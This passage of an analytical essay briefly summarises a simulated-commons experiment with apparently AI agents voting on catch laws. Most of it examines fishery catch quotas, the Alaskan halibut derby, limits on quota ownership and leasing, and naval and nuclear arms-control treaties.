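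The agents often proposed expulsions but seldom approved them. Of the 2,171 laws they proposed in the main experiment, 17 per cent would have expelled an agent named in the preview, and only 1.6 per cent of those passed. Limits on catches passed 35 per cent of the time. In a separate test, Rehm showed agents different versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. No agent in these groups had instructions to be ruthless, so the votes mainly concern who should suffer from a shortage. Still, a group that almost never expels anyone by name would be unlikely to expel a greedy member.

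Two changes helped when fish were scarce. With extended reasoning switched on, 11 of 40 groups finished without anyone starving, all by reducing their membership. With a starting reserve of 100 units, 11 of 40 groups also finished without anyone starving, and ten of those kept all five members by sharing out the reserve.

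## Did catch quotas end the race for fish?

Fourteen years before Hardin's essay, the economist Scott Gordon argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation arises because the sea's resources yield no economic rent under open access. In a fishery, rent is what remains of the catch's value after paying for the boats and the crews' time.

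Suppose running a boat for a season costs $40,000, including what its crew could earn ashore. Each boat's catch is worth $100,000, minus $2,000 for every boat on the fishing ground. With 15 boats, each lands $70,000 worth of fish and makes a profit of $30,000. A sixteenth boat would make $28,000, so somebody launches one. It costs the other 15 boats $2,000 each, or $30,000 in all, but its owner doesn't bear that loss. Boats keep joining until there are 30, each landing $40,000 worth of fish and making no profit.

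Nobody in this example is ruthless, but the result leaves careful owners vulnerable to competitors who are. If some owners save $5,000 a year by neglecting their safety gear, they can still make money with 30 boats on the fishing ground, so more owners like them join. Once the catch per boat falls to $35,000, the owners who neglect safety break even and the careful owners lose $5,000 a year.

### The halibut derby

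A cap on the total catch can protect the fish without protecting anyone's profit. Managers add up the landings and close the season when the total reaches the limit, so each crew's catch depends on how much it can land before then. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Smith, Birkenbach and Kaczan write that controlling the total catch does nothing to remove the incentive to race and can strengthen it.

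This happened to Pacific halibut, a large flatfish that crews catch on long lines of baited hooks. Kotlarov (2018) traces the history in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*. Managers had set scientific catch limits since the early twentieth century, but almost any boat could fish for halibut, from an open skiff to a converted crab boat. As more boats joined, managers kept shortening the season, from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980 and two or three by the late 1980s, when thousands of boats took part in what fishermen called a derby.

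Crews had to fish on the chosen days or miss most of the year's halibut. The Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission, a state agency, says this sometimes endangered small boats in bad weather. Crews in a hurry also lost or abandoned lines, which went on killing fish. Processors received most of the year's catch at once and had to freeze most of it.

Canada divided its halibut limit among its boats in 1992. Canadian crews could then sell fresh fish when the Alaskan season was closed, and they earned a premium of $2. According to Kotlarov, the higher Canadian prices did more than any other argument to win Alaskan fishermen over to quotas. Fishermen who had caught little in the years that would determine their shares remained firmly opposed. The regional council had approved quotas for halibut and sablefish, a deep-water fish, by seven to four in 1991, and the quotas took effect in 1995.

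### What a share changes

Each holder of an Alaskan quota owns a number of units. The holder's catch for the year is

(units held ÷ all units issued) × the year's catch limit

Managers calculate each crew's quota separately for each area. If Alaska were a single area, a crew with 0.1 per cent of the units could have landed 37,400 pounds in 1995, when the commercial limit was 37.4 million pounds. The same share would have allowed 59,000 pounds in 2003, when the limit was 59 million, and 16,000 pounds in 2014, when the limit had fallen to 16 million.

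In the earlier example of four boats with equal quotas, each crew can land its 75 tonnes whether it takes two weeks or six months. Crews can no longer take fish from each other's share by fishing faster, so each can wait for good weather or a better price. This works only if managers can stop crews from landing more than their quotas.

The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) compares the fishery before and after quotas began. The council was reviewing a programme it had designed, but the main changes are too large to depend on its judgement. The figures for lost gear come from Kotlarov and cover the ten years before quotas.

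| Alaskan halibut fishery | Before quotas (average of 1992–94) | With quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which boats fished, as a share of the longest possible season | 1% | 68–81% (1995–2014) |
| Active boats | 3,350 | 2,060 in 1995, 920 in 2014 |
| Landings | 48.2 million pounds, against a limit of 47.1 million | Below the limit every year |
| Share of production sold fresh | 20% | 48% (average of 1995–2014) |
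| Halibut killed each year by lost gear | 1.82 million pounds | 0.18 million pounds |

Halibut fishing farther south also suggests that the race would not have ended by itself. The International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC, 2026) recommended a commercial season from 26 March to 7 December 2026. But in one fishery outside the Alaskan programme, NOAA Fisheries' *Final Rule* (2026) gave boats 58 hours in June and another 58 in July, with a third opening if they had not reached the catch limit.

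The evidence that quotas made fishing safer is good for the early years and weaker after that. Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* reports that rescue cases and deaths fell sharply. Kotlarov cites later studies that found statistically significant reductions in lost vessels and deaths over the first six years. Some of this improvement may be due to fewer boats at sea. From 2001 to 2015, 15 people died in the halibut and sablefish fleets. Four fell overboard without wearing flotation devices, a danger that a longer season does not remove.

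Falling catch limits can't explain most of the decline in the number of boats. Between 1995 and 2003 the limit rose by more than half, while the fleet shrank from 2,060 boats to 1,336. Many owners had received quotas too small to be worth a trip, so they sold them or fished together on one boat. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out that most boats in the earlier fleet worked in other fisheries for the rest of the year, so that fleet was less wasteful than it looks.

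### A test on 39 fisheries

Halibut was the most famous derby in the United States, so it may have been an unusually easy case for quotas. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, studied all 39 American catch-share fisheries with suitable monthly records. They paired each with a similar fishery that had not adopted catch shares at the same time, and compared changes in how the catch was spread over the year.

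Suppose a fishery took three months to land 80 per cent of its catch before it adopted catch shares and five months afterwards, while its partner fishery went from three months to four over the same period. Something other than catch shares, such as the weather or fish prices, probably accounts for one of the two extra months, so the estimated effect of catch shares is one month.

The researchers estimated the average effect both by putting all the fisheries in a single model and by combining separate results for each pair. Both methods showed that catch shares lengthened the season. Birkenbach, in *Research highlight*, says that fisheries with catch shares took about a month longer on average to land 80 per cent of the catch. This is much less than the change in the halibut fishery, partly because some of the other fisheries already had rules that spread out the catch.

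The season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly for cheaper species that crews caught alongside more valuable ones. A crew with quotas for both may catch the cheap species quickly to leave more time for fishing carefully for the expensive one. The researchers consider this explanation likely but did not test it. If it is right, a shorter season for one species doesn't always indicate a race, because the crew may be choosing the schedule that earns it the most.

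The pairing makes the result much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, though it depends on how alike the paired fisheries were. The study also left out state-run fisheries, such as Alaskan salmon, and some that lacked monthly records, such as Alaskan crab.

### Did the fish recover?

Ending the race for fish does not necessarily save the fish. Supporters of catch shares expect them to do both, because a share becomes more valuable as the stock grows. This gives owners a reason to support a lower catch limit, but not to catch less than the limit allows them. Suppose each of the four boats owns a quarter of the quota, and every tonne left in the sea adds 1.3 tonnes to next year's limit. A crew that leaves 10 tonnes of its quota uncaught adds 13 tonnes to that limit but gets only 3.25 of them. If the authority instead cuts every crew's quota by 10 tonnes, each crew gets 13 tonnes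 back the next year.

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) looked for an effect in catch records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had catch shares. A fishery counted as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest catch up to then. By this measure, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003. Collapse was about half as common among fisheries with catch shares as among the others, and a first statistical estimate put the reduction at 13.7 percentage points.

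The comparison could mislead if governments introduced catch shares where fisheries were already in better condition. Many of the 121 catch-share fisheries were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. To try to correct for this, the researchers limited the comparison to ecosystems and types of fish that had some catch shares, matched catch-share fisheries with similar fisheries without them, and compared individual fisheries before and after the change.

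The matched comparisons still showed a gap of about 7 percentage points. They also suggested that each further year under catch shares lowered the risk of collapse by about half a point, enough to cancel the yearly rise in risk in other fisheries. Before the late 1970s, the fisheries that later adopted catch shares had been heading towards collapse much like the rest. On these estimates, if every fishery had switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9 per cent would have been in a state of collapse by 2003.

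These checks reduce the problem but do not remove it. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Some Facts About Catch Shares* notes that fisheries with catch shares tend to get more management effort overall. If a government introduces a strict total limit, better monitoring and individual shares together, matching by species and region can't separate their effects. The measure of collapse is also imperfect, because a fishery counts as collapsed when a strict new limit cuts its catch to a tenth of its peak, even if the fish are recovering. Costello, Gaines and Lynham used catches because nobody had a worldwide record of fish stocks.

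Later research has not settled the dispute. In *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) stood by the finding but acknowledged that other studies had both supported and challenged it. The Center for Agriculture and Food Systems cites research on American programmes in which catch shares reduced discards of unwanted species by an average of 31 per cent within five years and by up to 66 per cent over ten. But it reports little change in the total weight of fish in the sea.

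The halibut fishery helps explain that difference, because it had a total catch limit both before and after 1995. The individual quotas introduced that year stopped crews from exceeding the limit and greatly reduced the harm from lost gear, but the limit still largely determined how much they caught. The council's review found no direct link between the quotas and the size of the stock.

Halibut have since become much scarcer. National Fisherman's *Sanctions threats loom as IPHC sets historic low 2026 halibut harvest* reports that the weight of spawning fish has fallen by nearly 80 per cent since the late 1990s. The commission's assessment, IPHC (2025), links the recent decline to the small number of young fish that have joined the stock since 2006. Quotas let crews fish safely and profitably from a shrinking stock, but could not ensure that enough young fish joined it.

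### Bigger boats, discarded fish and the rush for quota

Each way of limiting a fishery restricts some parts of fishing but not others, and crews respond by doing more of what is unrestricted. A season limit, for example, restricts the number of fishing days but not how much a boat can catch each day. Suppose 2,000 boats each land 1,000 pounds a day, and managers want a total catch of 40 million pounds. They can keep the season open for 20 days. If every owner buys a longer boat with a bigger engine and lands 2,000 pounds a day, managers have to close the season after ten. Each crew still lands 20,000 pounds, but with a more expensive boat. Smith, Birkenbach and Kaczan list this overspending on vessel size and horsepower among the costs of the race.

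Individual quotas remove that reason to buy a bigger boat, but they limit the weight of fish a crew brings ashore, not the weight it kills. Suppose large fish sell for $6 a pound and small ones for $4, and a pound of either uses up a pound of quota. If catching another pound of large fish costs less than $2, the crew earns more by throwing the small fish overboard and continuing to fish. This practice, called highgrading, makes less sense during a derby, because a crew needs its time to catch as much as possible.

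The sablefish fleet's discards of other bottom-living fish fell from an average of 5,477 tonnes a year before quotas to 2,608 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2015, according to the council's review, because crews had more time to deal with what they caught. Discards of sablefish itself had been just under 400 tonnes a year and were generally higher after 1995. The review lists highgrading as a suspected cause, though better monitoring from 2013 may explain part of the later increase. The fleet also caught fewer immature sablefish under quotas, which may have helped the stock more than the extra discards hurt it.

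Nobody knows how much highgrading happened in the halibut fishery. The rules forbid crews to discard halibut of legal size, and official estimates assume crews comply. But halibut boats carried no observers until 2013, so no earlier records exist to test that assumption. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) judged that highgrading is unlikely to be profitable, and found that discards may rise or fall under quotas, depending on the fishery.

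The prospect of quotas can also start a race, because fishermen who expect the government to hand out shares according to past catches may get a larger share by landing more fish beforehand. Kotlarov describes how some owners kept fishing for halibut at a loss before the Alaskan programme began, to build up a catch record. The National Research Council recommends setting an early cut-off date for the catches that count and keeping to it. Alaska counted no catches after 1990, which limited the rush but left out people who started later.

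Boats can also move to places where the quotas do not apply. According to the National Research Council, limits on surf clams in federal waters could push boats into waters controlled by New Jersey and New York. On the high seas, a ship can escape some rules by switching to another country's flag.

Quotas also don't track most of what a ruthless owner sacrifices for profit. Suppose a careful owner clears $2 on each pound of fish, and a ruthless one clears $2.50 by neglecting maintenance and safety gear. If the law allows leasing, the ruthless owner can offer $2.25 a pound for the careful owner's quota. Both then earn 25 cents a pound more than without the deal, and the ruthless owner catches all the fish without having to race for them.

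## Did ownership limits keep fishing rights from concentrating?

A ruthless owner who can outbid a careful one for a year's lease can also outbid him for the quota itself. Suppose the ruthless owner again clears $2.50 on each pound of fish and the careful one $2, and both want a yearly return of 10 per cent. The permanent right to catch a pound a year is then worth $25 to the ruthless owner and $20 to the careful one, so both gain if the careful owner sells at a price in between. Tradable quotas end the race for fish, but competition still selects among owners, because quota keeps moving to whoever earns the most from each pound.

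A sale alone doesn't show that the buyer is ruthless, because an owner who clears $2.50 by burning less fuel would make the same offer. Ho studied Norway's change from non-tradable to tradable fishing permits in the 2000s and found that trading reduced fishers' production costs. An owner who puts two quotas on one boat also needs only one engine and one crew. In *Quota Consolidation in Norwegian Coastal Fisheries*, Abe, Nøstbakken and Wold (2024) found that smaller and older boats were more likely to leave once owners could combine quotas.

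But an owner can also outbid his rivals by giving his crew worse terms, though only if the crew can't find better jobs. Suppose fish sells for $6 a pound, the crew gets half, and the owner spends $1 of his half on fuel and upkeep. He clears $2, so that is the most he can pay to lease a pound of quota. A second owner has the same costs but subtracts the lease price before he splits the money with his crew. At a lease price of $2.50, his crew gets $1.75 instead of $3, and he still clears 75 cents. He could pay up to $4 without losing money.

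Fishing rights have become more concentrated in several countries with tradable quotas. According to Gunnlaugsson (2025), in *Governing fisheries for sustainability*, Iceland's ten largest firms held 24 per cent of the country's quota in 1992 and 58 per cent in 2013. In New Zealand, the twelve largest firms' share rose from 49 per cent in 1986 to 86 per cent by 2000. Gunnlaugsson favours tradable quotas for their economic and ecological benefits, but calls social exclusion an inherent risk.

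### Caps that came late or left out leases

American law prohibits anyone from acquiring an "excessive share" of fishing privileges but doesn't define the term. Regional councils propose a limit for each fishery. The Center for Agriculture and Food Systems at Vermont Law and Graduate School compared these limits in an April 2026 study.

| Fishery | Most that one party may own | Most that one party may hold, including leases |
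|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic surfclams | 35% | 65% |
| Mid-Atlantic ocean quahogs, another clam | 40% | 70% |
| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | About 2% to 15%, depending on the species | No limit for red snapper; 6% of all grouper and tilefish |
| Northeast groundfish, such as cod | 15.5%, averaged over all stocks | No limit on leases within a group of boats |

The surfclam programme began in 1990 without any cap. In 2009, NOAA Fisheries found that ownership of the quota was only mildly concentrated but its use was highly concentrated, because large firms leased quota from others. Many small firms could make more money by leasing out their quota than by running their boats. The agency decided in 2015 that the programme broke the rule on excessive shares, and the caps in the table followed in 2022. No firm had ever exceeded those levels. Under the caps, three owners could still hold all the surfclam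 quota, and two firms could take the entire catch.

By then, most of the job losses were long past. In the programme's first seven years, crew jobs in the two clam fisheries fell from about 600 to about 250. Much of this drop may simply reflect the saving from using fewer boats. But most of the remaining boats leased more quota than their owners held, and the owners often took the cost of leasing out of the crew's share of the revenue, as in the example above.

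In the Gulf of Mexico, the council set each cap at the largest share that anyone received when the programme started, so nobody had to sell. The caps also did little to limit catches. An official review found that the largest producers in every species group almost always landed more fish than the maximum share would cover, because they could lease the rest. An owner may also exceed a cap unnoticed by holding shares in several accounts, such as 5 per cent in each of two accounts when the cap is 6 per cent, because the council applies the cap to the lowest level of ownership it knows about.

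Some quota owners in the Gulf fishery profit without fishing. Large shareholders reportedly hold 75 per cent of the quota there, and some require the fishermen who lease it to sell them the catch at a low price. One fisherman estimated that a newcomer would need quota for 50,000 pounds of fish to earn $150,000 a year. At $40 a pound, this would cost $2 million, or more than thirteen years of that income.

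The Northeast programme had no ownership cap for years, and one man, Carlos Rafael, came to control 20 to 25 per cent of the fishery. The cap introduced in 2017 limits an owner's average share across all the fish stocks but not the share of any single stock. The programme allocates quota for 15 stocks, so a company could in principle own all the quota for two of them and none for the others, and average only 13.3 per cent.

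People who want to change these programmes helped with the Vermont study, and one of its reviewers came from the Catch Shares Reform Coalition. Its interviews with fishermen therefore call for some caution, but its account of the caps is based on regulations and official reviews.

A much stricter cap applies to bottom-living fish other than whiting off the Pacific coast, where nobody may control more than 2.7 per cent of the quota. In 2015, NOAA Fisheries determined that the Pacific Choice Seafood Company and related businesses together owned or controlled at least 3.8 per cent, and told the company to give up the excess. The company sued, and the case ended in 2020 when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the cap in *Pacific Choice Seafood v. Ross*.

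Pacific Choice argued that the agency would have chosen a higher limit if it had considered only market power, meaning a firm's ability to control prices. The court accepted that the agency could also try to keep small owner-operated boats and fishing communities in business. A regulator can therefore set a cap well below the level at which a firm could control prices.

### Who received the first shares

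Most programmes based the first shares on past catches, so the boats that had taken the most fish began with the most quota. The surfclam programme based 80 per cent of each boat's allocation on its catches from 1979 to 1988. It left out the two worst years and counted the four best years twice, to allow for breakdowns, lost markets and recent entry.

Suppose one boat landed 140 tonnes every year, while another landed 200 tonnes in four years out of ten and 100 in the other six. Both averaged 140 tonnes, but the formula would credit the second boat with 167. The other 20 per cent of the allocation depended on boat size, so owners who had bought bigger boats also gained from that part.

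According to the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems, the formula also reportedly gave some fishermen credit for illegal landings they had paid fines for. Hired captains received nothing for the clams they had caught, because the quota went to the boat owners. In the Gulf, one fisherman said that people who knew about the coming programme bought fishing endorsements from others and then received quota for the sellers' past catches.

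Early cut-off dates, which limit the rush to build up a catch record, have held up in court. Justia's *Pacific Dawn LLC v. Pritzker* (2016) summarises a dispute over Pacific whiting. The government issued rules in 2010 that based the first shares on fishing before 2003 or 2004. The companies that sued had fished much more in the years just before 2010, but the court upheld the earlier dates.

A council could instead auction the first shares, which would end the reward for past catches. But the owner who makes the most profit per pound of fish could still outbid the others, whether that profit comes from skill or from underpaying the crew.

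### Alaska's limits on trading

When Alaska introduced quotas for halibut and sablefish in 1995, the regional council restricted trading from the start. One concern was that larger operators would buy out smaller ones, according to Resources' *The Costs of Competing Goals in Fishery Management*. The council banned most leasing, except on boats that process their catch on board, most of which companies already owned. Quota owners generally also have to be on the boat when the crew catches the fish.

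The council turned most small allocations, those under 20,000 pounds, into permanent blocks that owners can only sell whole. One person can now hold at most three blocks of halibut quota or two of sablefish. These rules keep some small parcels on the market for newcomers. The council also limited who could buy most kinds of quota, and since 2014 buyers have had to qualify as crew members.

The council reserves between 20 and 100 per cent of the quota in some areas for coastal towns and villages in western Alaska. Six organisations represent these communities and have to invest the profits in community development. Since 2004, communities around the Gulf of Alaska have been able to form non-profit organisations to buy quota, but the council set none aside for them, so they have to find the money.

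Owners got around several of these rules. People who received quota at the start could send a hired skipper in their place if they owned part of the boat. Some took only a token stake in somebody else's boat, which made the arrangement much like a lease. In 1999 the council required them to own at least 20 per cent of the boat, and in 2014 it required them to have held that stake for twelve months. Other owners go to sea but stay in a luxury cabin while the crew fishes.

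The Center for Agriculture and Food Systems judges that, of the four programmes it profiled, Alaska's does the most to keep fishing communities involved. Even so, the halibut fleet shrank by more than half between 1995 and 2014, and an official review in 2024 found that many small rural communities still had little access to the fishery because their residents held so little quota. *The Efficiency Costs of Transfer and Consolidation Constraints* (Nøstbakken and Wold, 2025) cites research by Sutherland and Edwards which found that the trading rules did not stop populations and revenues from falling in Alaska's remote communities. Those communities might have lost more without the rules.

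### What the limits cost

Limits on trading can keep quota with owners who fish at higher cost. Alaska issued both restricted and unrestricted quota, so economists could estimate the resulting loss. *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs* (Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew, 2015) puts it at 25 per cent of the rent (the value left after costs) in the halibut fishery and 9 per cent in the sablefish fishery.

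Nøstbakken and Wold looked for a similar effect in Norway's coastal cod fishery. Norway sorts quotas into four groups by the length of the boats that originally held them, and limits how much quota an owner can combine on one boat. The limits are looser for the groups with longer boats. For most of the period studied, people could buy quota only together with a boat, so quota had no separate price. The researchers used tax records of 2,260 purchases between 2009 and 2017 to estimate how much each extra tonne of cod quota added to the purchase price, after allowing for differences such as the boat's age, width and engine power.

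The paper's introduction gives estimated quota prices of about 25 to 140 kroner per kilo, but the preferred estimates in the table cover a wider range. A kilo of quota can cost more than a kilo of cod, which sold for about 17 kroner in 2017, because quota gives its owner the right to fish year after year.

| Original length of boat | Most cod quota on one boat, as a multiple of its original quota | Estimated value of quota, in kroner per kilo |
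|---|---|---|
| Under 11 metres | 1, though two boats' quotas could be fished together from 2010 | 27 |
| 11 to 14.9 metres | 2 in 2009, 5 in 2017 | 56 |
| 15 to 20.9 metres | 3 in 2009, 6 in 2017 | 85 |
| 21 to 27.9 metres | 3 in 2009, 6 in 2017 | 164 |

Quota is worth least where the limit is tightest, and the order is the same in the researchers' other tests. The size of the effect is much less certain. The two groups with the longest boats had the same limit, set as a multiple of their starting quota, so the multiple alone can't explain why one group's quota appears to be worth almost twice as much. Nøstbakken and Wold point out that boats in the top group generally started with more quota, so the same multiple let them hold quota for more fish. But the difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant, and the estimate for the top group ranges from 70 kroner in purchases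 of several boats to 266 in purchases of one. Less than a fifth of the boats in any group had reached their limit in any year from 2004 to 2018, though a limit can also lower the price for buyers who expect to reach it later.

A lower quota price doesn't always mean a fishery produces less. In the leasing example, the owner who charged his crew for the lease could bid almost $4 a pound, while the other could bid only $2. A rule that excluded the first owner might halve the price of quota without reducing the catch or raising the cost of fishing. Cheaper quota also helps newcomers. Aspelund (2025) notes that trade restrictions can benefit workers by increasing employment or by keeping earnings from concentrating, which matters most when workers can't earn as much elsewhere.

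Norway also discourages concentration by deducting a share of transferred quota. When an owner moves 100 tonnes of quota from one boat to another and retires the first boat, he keeps 80 tonnes, and the other 20 go to the whole group. The transferred quota returns to the group after 20 or 25 years, with the first returns due at the end of 2026. This resembles Bostrom's tax on the faster-growing type, with the revenue going partly to its rivals, but the deduction applies to skilful and ruthless buyers alike.

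The government didn't let owners of the smallest boats combine quotas permanently, because it wanted to protect jobs in rural areas. But in 2010, partly for safety, it allowed two fishers to catch both their quotas with one boat, and a year later it let a person who owned two boats do the same. By 2017, 55 per cent of the active boats in the group took part, and in more than half of these cases both boats had the same owner. The owner had to keep the second boat in working order even if nobody fished from it, so the limit preserved some boats without protecting the jobs on them.

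### Counting linked owners together

Norway's limits for coastal cod apply to each boat, so an owner can get more quota by buying more boats. Abe and colleagues therefore counted owners as well as boats. The number of owners fell from 2,483 in 2003 to 1,377 in 2017. Some would have left anyway, since the number of Norwegians whose main occupation was fishing had been falling since at least 1940. To isolate the effect of new rules that allowed quotas to be combined, the researchers compared groups that could already combine them with groups that could not yet. They found that the new rules raised the chance that a boat would leave the fishery by at least 5 percentage points in the short run.

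In the groups that could combine quotas, quota moved towards the boats that already held the most. In the smallest group, the distribution of quota barely changed. Abe and colleagues also found that concentration across the fishery was still far too low to give anyone monopoly power.

Stewart, Moriarity and Yandle's *Consolidation and control in the New Zealand quota managed inshore fishery* examined the 18 most valuable inshore species in the 2017–18 fishing year. To identify common control behind different company names, it treated companies that shared a director as one owner. It measured concentration with a standard index that squares each owner's percentage share and adds the results. Ten equal owners would score 1,000 and four would score 2,500. American competition authorities regard anything below 1,500 as unconcentrated.

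Even after these mergers, every species scored below 1,500 for concentration of quota ownership. But the number of quota owners for inshore finfish had fallen by an average of 54 per cent since 1986. In deep water, where fishing requires larger boats, the four biggest owners held more than 80 per cent of the quota for important species such as hoki and orange roughy. The law allows one owner to hold up to 45 per cent of the quota for either species.

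Quota ownership also understates the influence of the companies that buy and process the fish. On average, for each inshore finfish species in New Zealand, the four largest processors and their affiliates together owned 38 per cent of the quota and caught 12.6 per cent of the fish, but received 63 per cent of the total catch. Many independent crews own no quota, so they rely on a processor to sell them the right to land fish that year, and they sell their catch to that processor in return. The country's ownership limits, which range from 10 to 45 per cent, don't apply to these yearly rights.

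Stewart and colleagues say that many of these arrangements have lasted for decades and benefit both sides, and that the processors' control is not yet at a critical level. However, a company could own all the quota for a species in one area and still be under the national limit. A crew that fished only there would have to get its yearly rights to that species from that company.

### Setting a cap that works

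A regulator should set the ownership cap before trading begins. Once owners have borrowed to buy quota, they have a strong reason to oppose any rule that lowers its price. American law allows the government to reduce or revoke quota without compensation, and a court confirmed this in 2023, but fishery councils rarely use the power. Owners who would lose can object at the councils' public hearings. In the Gulf, fishermen who criticised the programme at council meetings have faced retaliation, according to the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems.

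To reduce concentration, a cap also has to be lower than the largest existing holding. The surfclam cap only limited future growth, while the Pacific cap of 2.7 per cent forced a company to give up quota. Regulators can give owners time to sell, as long as they set a deadline.

The cap should cover the quota a firm uses as well as the quota it owns, and should combine the holdings of all companies with the same ultimate owner. Suppose the cap is 25 per cent, and a firm owns 20 per cent of the quota in its own name, owns 15 per cent through a subsidiary, and leases another 25 per cent. A regulator who checks only each company's registered holdings would find neither company over the cap. Adding the subsidiary's quota brings the firm's total to 35 per cent, and adding the leased quota brings it to 60 per cent.

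To calculate how much quota someone controls, the regulator needs to know who owns or controls each company and who leases from whom. American agencies collect some of this information but publish little of it. ProPublica reporters who investigated ownership in one programme could not find out how much quota anyone had leased.

Even a cap that meets all these conditions leaves room for many small ruthless owners. If nobody may use more than 5 per cent of the quota, twenty owners could divide the whole fishery and each deduct the cost of leases from their crews' pay. A minimum standard could ban this deduction directly. In the earlier example, the second owner could then pay at most $2 a pound for a lease, the same as his rival, instead of almost $4.

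## What happened when states capped their weapons?

States that cap their weapons have no agency above them to punish violations, as a fisheries agency can by fining an owner who exceeds a cap or taking away his quota. Each state has to find out for itself whether its rivals are complying, and each can leave the agreement. They still have a strong reason to try, because much of what one state spends on weapons only cancels out what another has spent. In an arms race, two rivals could keep the same balance of power with half the weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output.

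### Battleships, then cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. The table shows how many 35,000-ton ships each total allowed. The last column gives the limits on heavy cruisers that three of the countries accepted in 1930.

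| Country | Capital ships, in total tons (1922) | Ships of 35,000 tons this allowed | Heavy cruisers (1930) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 18 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 12 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | No limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | No limit |

US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, some still under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. Most of this plan went ahead, and the five countries agreed to start almost no new battleships for ten years. Japan stood to save a lot, because its navy had been taking nearly a third of the national budget.

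The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a navy could build. Most cruisers of the time were much smaller, but the maximum soon became the standard size. By the end of 1928, Britain had started thirteen of these large cruisers, two of them for Australia, and Japan and the United States had started eight each. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed to produce a limit, and in 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more.

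A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the number of heavy cruisers. It also limited the total tonnage of light cruisers and restricted their guns to 6.1 inches, but it didn't limit the number of guns on each ship. Japan then designed light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States answered with ships with fifteen 6-inch guns. Shortly before the Pacific war, Japan turned its fifteen-gun ships into heavy cruisers by replacing their guns with 8-inch ones.

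Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes the 10-to-6 ratio as one the United States and Britain imposed on Japan, and as a case of states using arms control to gain an advantage. In return, Japan got limits on fortified bases in the Pacific, which made it harder for either side to attack the other. But many Japanese officers wanted a ratio of 10 to 7 or better, and a fixed ratio gives the country with the smaller share a reason to leave once it thinks it can do better. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

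### Launchers, then warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements known together as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles. The other agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. A launcher is a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine. The Americans had 1,054 silos and 656 tubes, and the Soviets about 1,618 silos and 740 tubes. (Each side could add some tubes if it retired old land-based launchers.)

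The Soviet Union got the larger quota, but the agreement did not limit bombers, of which the United States had more, or the number of warheads on each missile. American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The table shows the American force in the late 1970s, with typical loads.

| American missile | Launchers | Separately aimed warheads on each | Warheads in total |
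|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Polaris (submarines) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Poseidon (submarines) | 496 | 10 | 4,960 |
| All | 1,710 | | 7,274 |

The number of launchers was the same as in 1972, but they held more than four times as many warheads as they would have with one per missile. The Soviet Union followed a few years later. By about 1984 it had 818 land-based multiple-warhead missiles, which could carry roughly 5,800 warheads.

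The move to multiple warheads began before SALT I, when the first Minuteman III missiles went into their silos in 1970. The two governments had discussed a ban on multiple warheads that year. Satellites could count silos, but they couldn't see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The Americans wanted inspectors, but the Soviets refused to admit them. The Soviets proposed a ban on production that would have let them keep testing until they caught up.

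The extra warheads also made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses up two missiles for each one it destroys, but with ten per missile, it can destroy five missiles with one. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never approved the treaty.

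### Counting warheads

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited warheads as well. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could deploy 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use, so that neither could keep a large reserve of empty launchers it could quickly fill.

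Each side could make 18 inspections a year. On ten of them, the inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads first, which let the inspectors check the number without seeing the design.

The treaty did not count every weapon. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20 weapons. A country with 60 bombers and 1,490 missile warheads would have been exactly at the limit, even though its bombers could carry at least 960 weapons. The treaty also left out warheads in storage and shorter-range nuclear weapons. Each country's total stockpile contains more than 5,000 warheads, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

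Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 because of American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data, and the United States did the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the State Department later found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

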